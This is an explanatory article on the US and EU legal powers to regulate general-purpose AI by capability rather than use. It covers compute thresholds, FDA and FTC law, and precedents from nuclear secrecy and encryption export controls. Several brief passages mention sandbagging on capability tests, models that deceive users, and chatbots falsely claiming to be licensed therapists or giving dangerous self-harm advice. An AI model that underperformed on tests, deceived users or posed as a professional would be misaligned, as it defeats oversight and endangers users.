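# Legal Authority to Regulate What General-Purpose AI Can Do

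## What it means to regulate a capability, and where the power to do so comes from

Capability-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) applies to a model because of what it can do, regardless of how its buyers use it. Most technology law instead applies to particular uses, such as flying passengers, diagnosing a disease, or deciding who gets a loan. The difference matters most for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because one model can do many tasks and developers can build it into many products. Several governments now have rules for the most capable of these models. Their legal power to regulate capabilities became an urgent question in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export control law to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

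Suppose a developer sells one model to a hospital, a bank and the public. The hospital uses it to flag brain scans that may show a stroke, and US medical device law applies because the software's purpose is diagnosis. The bank uses it to assess loan applicants, and fair lending law applies just as it would to a human loan officer. The public uses it as a chatbot, and general consumer protection law applies. Now suppose the model can also find exploitable flaws in the software that runs a power grid. All three customers have bought access to that ability, but whether these laws apply does not depend on the model having it. The medical regulator can keep the stroke product off the market, but the developer can still sell the model to everyone else.

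### Uses, models and companies

A rule can apply to a model's uses, its capabilities or the company that builds it. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue for regulating uses. Older AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all helped someone make a decision about a person, so regulators could write common rules on discrimination, privacy and notice. A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, which raise concerns about unsuitable material, invented facts and security holes respectively. The only things these applications share are technical properties of the model, such as its size. The paper argues that rules based on those properties end up broad in scope and shallow in substance.

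In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) agree that the model is a poor target for regulation but doubt that its uses are a better one. Some of the dangers that concern them, such as a model that deceives its users, arise during training, and a hospital or bank using the model has little ability to detect them. Use-based rules can also cover a very wide range of activity. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to a job. It defined a decision so loosely that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media.

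They propose regulating the company instead. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, but it regulates banks as companies, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Such a law could address hazards not tied to a single model, such as poor staff vetting or the theft of a secret training method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and get comparable abilities with much less computing. The law would miss a small firm that built a very capable model this way while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

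Legislators can combine these approaches in one law. The European Union's main AI law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). In the example above, the loan software and the model inside it would fall under different chapters of that law.

### Why laws use stand-ins for capability

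A law aimed at dangerous abilities would ideally name only those abilities. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By then, someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities may be indeterminate during training, when some of the risks first appear.

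Testing helps less than one might expect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, notes that scores on standard tests shift with the wording of the questions. A model may fail a task because the tester prompted it poorly, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. After release, further training, access to software tools or more computing time per question can all raise a model's ability above what the test measured.

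Laws therefore rely on stand-ins. One is performance relative to other models. The EU's Act, for example, refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard moves with the technology, but someone has to establish which models are the most advanced and how to compare others with them. Another stand-in is a specific dangerous ability named in the law, such as helping to make a biological weapon. This comes closest to the harm the law is meant to prevent, but it also gives developers a reason not to test for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company that never investigates a dangerous ability never produces the evidence that would bring it under the law.

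A developer's revenue or research spending is easier to establish because its accountants already track it. California and New York both use revenue to single out large developers. This keeps small firms outside the rules, but a developer's revenue provides no information about any particular model.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common proxy for capability. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can roughly check it without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues consider it the best proxy available before release, but they would use it only to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer examination.

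### Estimating training compute

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token goes through the model twice. A forward pass produces a prediction, and a backward pass works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the learned numbers (also called weights) that make it up. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token, which gives the standard estimate:

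training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on fifteen trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations (six times the parameters times the tokens). That is nine times the EU Act's threshold of 10^25, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its developer takes on extra duties. But it is just under the 10^26 threshold in both President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so neither would have covered the model.

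The formula is accurate enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a smaller example from the Commission's guidelines, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens come to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, as the formula predicts.

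Whether a model crosses a threshold can still depend on how many of its parameters are active and how the developer counts computation. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. If the trillion-parameter model above activated a tenth of them, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10^24, below both thresholds. A developer can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed the chips achieved, typically 20% to 60%. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^25 by one method could exceed 10^26 by the other.

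The larger problem is that even a correct count of training operations is an unreliable guide to a model's capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. The biggest training runs have also grown four- to fivefold annually, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Belfield's figure, which puts it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10^26, mainly to give regulators a manageable number of models to examine. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

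Computing used after the main training phase raises a different problem. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then refine it, for instance by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens omits the refinement, which took roughly 20% of the computing for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A regulator can add refinement to the total, but the total would still understate its effect, because refinement can improve particular skills far more than its share of the computing suggests.

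Thresholds based on training compute do not count computing at run time. In September 2024, the month California's bill was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, which does better the longer it works on a question. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Ansari surveyed the EU's AI Act, the Biden order and Britain's emerging code of practice and found no duty that depends on run-time computing.

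Even the word "training" needs a legal definition. Developers often use one model to write practice material for another, and they restart runs that fail partway. Lawmakers must decide whether that computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect American states to decide differently, so one state's law might cover a model that another's does not.

### Where legal power comes from

A government that has defined what it wants to regulate also needs the legal power to regulate it. In the US, Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and an agency may do only what a statute authorises. The president can use an executive order to direct how agencies use their existing powers, but not to give them new ones. The president also holds some powers directly under the Constitution, chiefly over the military and foreign affairs, but these are seldom enough to command a private company at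 home.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, looked for an existing agency that could restrict advanced models before anyone puts them to a particular use. The Food and Drug Administration may regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration may regulate it in aircraft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards for AI but has no statutory power to enforce them. Mark and Scher concluded that no agency had general authority over the models themselves and that Congress would have to grant it. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic tested that conclusion nine months later.

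Judges ultimately decide whether an old statute covers a new technology. Until 2024, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, they also look for clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance.

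Even an agency with the necessary authority must follow a procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and gives reasons for the final version. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations are especially likely to be catastrophic. A legislature may pick such a rough number anyway, but an agency would have to defend it in court. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment, so an agency that can present an AI restriction as a matter of foreign affairs may be able to act much faster.

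US state legislatures, by contrast, need no specific grant of power, because states have a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. This power is limited by the federal Constitution, including its protection of speech, and by valid federal laws that displace state ones. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, three states had used it by August 2026 to pass safety laws for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time.

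The European Union is closer to a federal agency, because it may act only where its member countries have given it power in the treaties. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely across its single market. National security remains the responsibility of each member country, so the EU cannot base its rules for AI models on the kind of national security law that American officials have used.

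How far a government's power over a capability extends therefore depends on what the law applies to, which text grants the power, what procedure the government must follow, and who can review its decision. All four are fairly settled for the hospital's stroke software in the United States. The law applies to the intended medical use, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act grants the power, the FDA generally reviews such a product before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer can challenge a refusal in federal court.

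## Medical software: how the law regulates an application

The hospital's stroke software falls under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines a device, in essence, as an article intended to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition covers computer programs as well as scalpels and pacemakers. It sets no threshold of power or complexity, so a simple dose calculator can be a device even if a far more capable chatbot is not.

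### The intended-use test

A maker cannot avoid the definition just by denying a medical purpose. *Meaning of intended uses* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bases intended use on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can prove that intent from the maker's claims (such as an advertisement promising that an app detects skin cancer), the product's design, or the way the maker distributes it (such as selling the app only to dermatology clinics).

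Of the evidence considered under the intended-use test, a product's design is the most closely related to its capabilities. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes the FDA as saying it may consider a product's characteristics when deciding whether the product meets the device definition. A program that accepts only brain scans and produces only a probability of stroke has no plausible non-medical purpose, whatever its label claims. A general-purpose model can discuss both brain scans and tax law, so its design is much weaker evidence that the developer intends it for diagnosis. The regulation also lets the FDA consider whether a maker knows that customers use its product for a purpose it never advertised. Chatbot developers know that people ask about symptoms, which gives the agency an untested argument for regulating their products.

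Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software* lists the five exclusions: administrative software, wellness apps, electronic health records, programs that store or display data from devices, and some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises on care. Decision support has the most complicated exclusion. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, such software escapes the definition only if it meets four conditions:

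- Its maker does not intend it to analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's history or published treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

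Congress allowed the health secretary to bring an excluded software function back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and take comments.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that it went beyond the statute by adding requirements to the four conditions. The agency loosened its position in January 2026. It no longer plans to enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking,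 blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will oversee the same program as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, when a doctor has less time to question the prediction, even if the program is no more capable.

### One model, three products

Suppose a developer trains a language model that can process text and images, and offers it to the public as a chatbot. One software firm uses the model to build a note-taking tool for doctors, and another uses it to build a tool that reads scans.

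The chatbot is probably not a device, because its developer does not offer it for a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the presence of AI alone does not make a product a device. The note-taking tool will usually also fall outside the definition. If it only drafts a record of the visit for the doctor to correct, it resembles the patient summaries that the guidance lists as non-device functions. But if the firm adds suggested diagnoses, the tool must meet all four conditions for decision support to stay outside the definition. An update could therefore turn it into a device even if the underlying model stays the same.

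The scan reader is a device because it analyses medical images. Under its guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a recommended diagnosis, so long as a professional reviews and finalises the draft. But the agency will oversee a program that produces the findings from the image itself.

The FDA reviews the product that a radiologist uses, but a patient can upload the same scan to the public chatbot, which the FDA has not reviewed, and get an opinion from the same model. This gap is odd because the patient is much less able than the radiologist to spot a mistake.

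The firm selling the scan reader is responsible for satisfying the FDA. The developer of the underlying model would become a device maker if it marketed its own chatbot for diagnosis, but not normally by supplying a general model to other firms. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that guides firms through FDA review, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." GenAI, or generative AI, refers to systems that produce text, images or other content. In the August 2026 discussion paper that Innolitics describes, the FDA proposed evaluating the finished product as users encounter it, not the underlying model on its own.

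The firm selling the device may know little about how the developer trained the model or when the model will change. The FDA has suggested a confidential file that model developers could submit and device makers could cite. It might cover training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker that discloses the capsule's ingredients to the agency but not to the drug company that uses it. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA asked what would make such a file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A law that applied to the models themselves could require developers to provide this information.

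### Routes to market and later updates

The FDA has three main routes for reviewing a device before it goes on sale:

- **510(k) clearance.** The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
- **De Novo classification.** This is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. Later products can use it as their own predicate.
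- **Premarket approval.** This is for the highest-risk devices. The maker must provide scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

UpDoc, a diabetes app, shows how a product containing a language model can get 510(k) clearance. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the app gives them insulin instructions under a plan set by their doctor. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the predicate was an insulin-management product called d-Nav. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The summary lists no clinical studies.

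The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Six months later, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced what it called the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while the language model handles the conversation. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. The clearance is therefore good evidence that the agency will accept a language model in a narrow supporting role, but there is still little evidence of how it would judge one that made medical decisions.

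A significant change to cleared software normally requires a new submission. Since 2022 the statute has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new insulin products, extra languages and other ways of entering data. Every update must pass all of the company's tests and leave the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Under the FDA's clearance letter, changes within the plan need no new submission, but a major change in intended use requires one.

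Such plans work best when the device maker controls the changes. If the developer of the underlying model alters it without warning, the cleared product may behave differently even though its maker changed nothing. The FDA raises this problem in its discussion paper and asks the industry how to handle it.

### The FDA's recent work on generative AI

The FDA's digital health advisory committee first met on generative AI in November 2024 and considered chatbots for mental health a year later. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

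The FDA asked the committee to imagine a therapy chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression, and then to consider wider uses that could rely on the same underlying model. The maker might sell the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, let it diagnose and treat depression by itself, or extend it to several conditions. Committee members wanted stronger evidence as the uses widened, and considered autonomous treatment of several conditions the riskiest. They would consider a nonprescription version only for mild depression, and wanted proof that it worked as well as supervised use.

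The chair had set aside broadly available AI tools at the start of the meeting, but members of the public kept bringing them up. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, two university researchers, told the committee that many chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed therapists and that some had given dangerous advice about self-harm. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, replied in effect that existing FDA policy already dealt with the main risks of such products. The meeting record contains no example of the FDA having treated a general chatbot as a device.

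In August 2026 the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices. Under the approach it describes, the agency would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In examples from the paper given by Innolitics, recommending a cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though both are only advice. The FDA would then test the product somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on standard exercises and then, where necessary, in increasingly realistic clinical settings. The exercises would cover abilities such as recognising an emergency, admitting uncertainty and resisting attempts to push the software beyond its permitted role.

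The FDA's proposals would bring capability testing into device law, but intended use would still determine which products the agency tests. The web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the proposals fit existing law or need new authority. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 public comments. Among them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported ranking devices by risk but asked the agency not to extend the word "device" beyond its meaning in the statute.

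### The Federal Trade Commission

A company whose chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed therapist may break the law even if the chatbot is not a medical device. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, with exceptions such as banks. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

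The FTC can therefore act directly against a model's developer, which the FDA usually cannot. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of US law written while President Biden's AI order was in force, counts the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing tools. But the commission still needs a practice to challenge, such as a false claim or careless handling of customers' data. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human one. The complaint concerned the gap between the advertising and the product, so a more modest advertisement would have avoided it.

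Another 2024 case came closer to regulating a capability. Rytr sold an AI writing tool with a feature for generating customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to produce detailed fake ones. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and in December 2025 the commission set aside its order against the company. The FTC had challenged a feature sold for writing reviews, and did not claim that the ability to write a fake review, which any general-purpose model has, was illegal by itself.

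### What use-based law does well, and what it misses

When the law regulates an application, the regulator can test whether it does its job, such as whether a scan reader finds enough of the strokes in the patients it is meant for. Wang and colleagues point out that a task-specific system has a clear target for testing, a limited range of inputs and known correct answers, so different evaluators can repeat the test and compare results. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its scores on broad abilities may be a poor guide to its performance in a hospital.

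The FDA can also draw on the clinicians on its staff, its long experience with trials and established engineering standards. UpDoc's submission, for example, cited an international standard for medical software development and FDA guidance on cybersecurity and usability. The agency can leave appointment software alone and ask for more evidence when a mistake could kill someone.

These strengths depend on someone offering a product for a recognised use. Products can be widely used for medical purposes without being offered for them, as the discussion of medical chatbots at the 2025 meeting showed. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that companies market products one way while people use them as mental health tools. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research group, argued that the line between wellness and treatment was flawed because a user with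 mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. The FDA could address some of these concerns by interpreting intended use more broadly, but it would then have to explain why a chatbot that answers medical questions is a device and a search engine is not.

A review that begins when a company wants to sell a medical product also comes too late for dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model. LawAI is concerned with models that could help terrorists or hostile states acquire biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A thief would gain those abilities even if the developer had never marketed the model for any use. An "FDA for AI" would therefore need a different trigger for review than the one the FDA uses.

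Deliberate misuse is even harder to address with this kind of law. The FDA's main leverage is its control over market access, since companies submit evidence because they want to sell their devices legally. Someone using a model to design a pathogen has no product to sell or label to get approved. Criminal law can punish that person afterwards, but medical device law does not let the FDA make the model's developer remove the model's ability to help or restrict who can use it. Like Mark and Scher, LawAI expected full oversight of frontier models to require new legislation. Most of the existing powers it considered promising came from national security and trade law, including the Defense Production Act and export controls.

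## Nuclear knowledge and encryption: earlier controls on a technology itself

Unlike medical device law, national security law can restrict a technology before anyone offers it for a particular use. The United States has restricted nuclear energy this way since 1946, and for decades it did the same with encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. Congress wrote a dedicated statute for nuclear energy, but officials relied on general powers over exports to control encryption. Software authors sued them under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Those lawsuits are the closest precedents in American law for a dispute over a licence to release an AI model.

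### The Atomic Energy Acts

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any law required it. As Mark and Scher recount, Leo Szilard and others withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. One unpublished paper reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite incorrectly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

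Congress made secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian commission. A second Act, in 1954, opened nuclear power to private companies. Under the 1954 Act, a company needs a licence to hold plutonium or enriched uranium, which the Act calls special nuclear material, and federal permission to build and run a reactor. It needs both even if it only generates electricity, because the same material can fuel a bomb. This is capability-based regulation, but Congress had an easier job than AI legislators do, because an inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment.

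The Act also controls information. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Unlike most government secrets, Restricted Data is secret without an official having to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret". As worded, the Act covers even a bomb design that a physicist works out at home without government money or documents.

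The 1954 Act added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data but made declassification easier, allowing it where release would pose no "undue risk" to national defence. Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe the disclosure will injure it or help a foreign nation. Prosecutions are rare, partly because a public trial can reveal more of the secret. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

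### *United States v. The Progressive*

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the text for accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction barring the magazine from publishing the technical details until the court decided the case.

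Such an order is a prior restraint, because it stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Warren relied on a narrow exception from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court said that a government might block publication of the sailing dates of troop transports in wartime. He considered the technical details of a hydrogen bomb comparable.

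The magazine argued that Morland's information was already public. Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not, and that Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant facts and put them together. He doubted that the article would help an amateur ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"), but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time, some 26 years after the first American test. Warren also reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

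In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren thought his case was different because those papers were historical, because the government had shown little danger from them beyond embarrassment, and above all because Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information. He also concluded that he could have issued the injunction even without the statute.

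That last conclusion would matter most for AI, because no comparable statute covers AI, but it is the least secure part of the opinion. The test Warren took from the Pentagon Papers case requires that publication "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren declared the test met, but his supporting finding was that the article "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed to build a weapon.

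No higher court reviewed his reasoning. The government gave up after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter with much of the same information, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Seventh Circuit, 1979). One trial court's opinion does not bind other courts, so whether the born-secret rule is constitutional remains open. The injunction had also failed in practice, because it bound only the magazine and other people had worked out the same information.

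The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle. It told Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering, where the public might need to debate a discovery too dangerous to publish in full.

### Why the Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI models

Restricted Data covers only information about nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, so a model's weights do not qualify just because the model is powerful. The Act might still apply in limited cases, because the definition depends on the subject of the information and not on its author. For example, a chatbot's answer containing a workable bomb design could be Restricted Data.

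LawAI describes how an administration might try to stretch this into a licensing system. A sufficiently advanced model might infer weapon designs from public sources, somewhat as Morland did. The Department of Energy could declare that any model failing certain safety criteria could probably do so, and then require its developer to get the kind of permit that already governs access to Restricted Data. LawAI considers this unlikely. The government might be unable to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the country, and a court might reject the permit system as a prior restraint. Even if the plan worked, its legal basis would be the model's nuclear knowledge, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its skill in biology or hacking.

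Mark and Scher think the Atomic Energy Act is a workable template for a new law that would let an agency classify AI research, but AI controls would have to rely more on secrecy than nuclear controls do. A country that learns how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can guard, whereas someone who obtains an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run it.

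### Encryption as a munition

The United States controlled encryption because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president put military items on the US Munitions List and require a State Department licence to export them. Until 1996 the list included cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The control therefore applied to a capability, whether the customer was an army or a bank. According to a government filing about the rules that followed, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the National Security Agency wanted officials to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of the ideas it contained.

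In December 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulates goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department treated encryption more strictly than other software, denying it the exceptions for programs that were publicly available, came out of basic research or had foreign equivalents. Posting an encryption program online counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. An author could send a book containing the program's code abroad without a licence, but needed one to send the same code on a floppy disk.

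### Key length as a measure of capability

Officials decided which encryption companies could sell abroad largely by key length. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one, so each extra bit doubles the work.

In the early 1990s the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values, which a machine testing a billion keys a second could try in 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years to try every 56-bit key and about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

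Key length has an advantage over training compute as a legal threshold because an official can read it off the product's design, and it sets an exact upper limit on the work needed to break a message. But it is only an indirect measure of the encryption's strength, since an attacker may find a shortcut through a badly designed cipher however long its keys are.

Fixed limits on key length also went out of date quickly, because keys that had once given reasonable protection gave almost none as computers got faster. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The fixed compute thresholds in AI laws go out of date in a similar way.

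### The lawsuits over encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction absurd. To show why, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turns any suitable hash function into an encryption system. He described it in an academic paper, in source code, and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, and did not exempt the paper until 1995, after he had sued.

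A federal district court ruled for Bernstein three times, first against the State Department and then against the Commerce Department. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which another program produces from source code for a computer to run. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. In her view, requiring a licence to publish source code was open to a First Amendment challenge, just as requiring one to publish equations would be.

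The government replied that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas it expressed. Fletcher thought this argument went too far, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and a government that could censor anything with a function could then censor speech.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but thought it was usually more like a tool for building a machine. He reasoned that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages private, and that few can read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck down the licensing scheme for everyone.

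The panel ruled narrowly, objecting to the way the government licensed source code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants had no right to go to court. The panel did not treat all software as speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle did not involve any.

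### Why the encryption controls gave way

In September 1999, four months after the panel's decision, the White House announced that companies could export encryption products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review. The Commerce Department put the change into force in January 2000 and also let people post publicly available source code online without a licence if they notified the government.

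Foreign supply had made the old controls hard to defend. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption, and Swiss researchers had published a widely used cipher in 1991. Foreign programmers could also legally get American code in print. Volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of the source code for PGP, a popular email encryption program, and turned them back into working software. The government had foreseen this loophole and reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, but using that right would have meant requiring export licenses for books.

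American companies had to sell products with weaker encryption abroad than at home. Netscape, for example, offered foreign users a version of its browser with 40-bit encryption. As shopping and banking moved online, the controls also made ordinary customers less secure.

Litigation added to the pressure, but it is hard to say how much, since no final judgment forced the government to act. Two weeks after the White House announcement, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Ninth Circuit, 30 September 1999). That opinion is the one people most often cite for the idea that code is speech, but because it was withdrawn, it is not binding law anywhere. The new rules came out before the rehearing could take place, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003.

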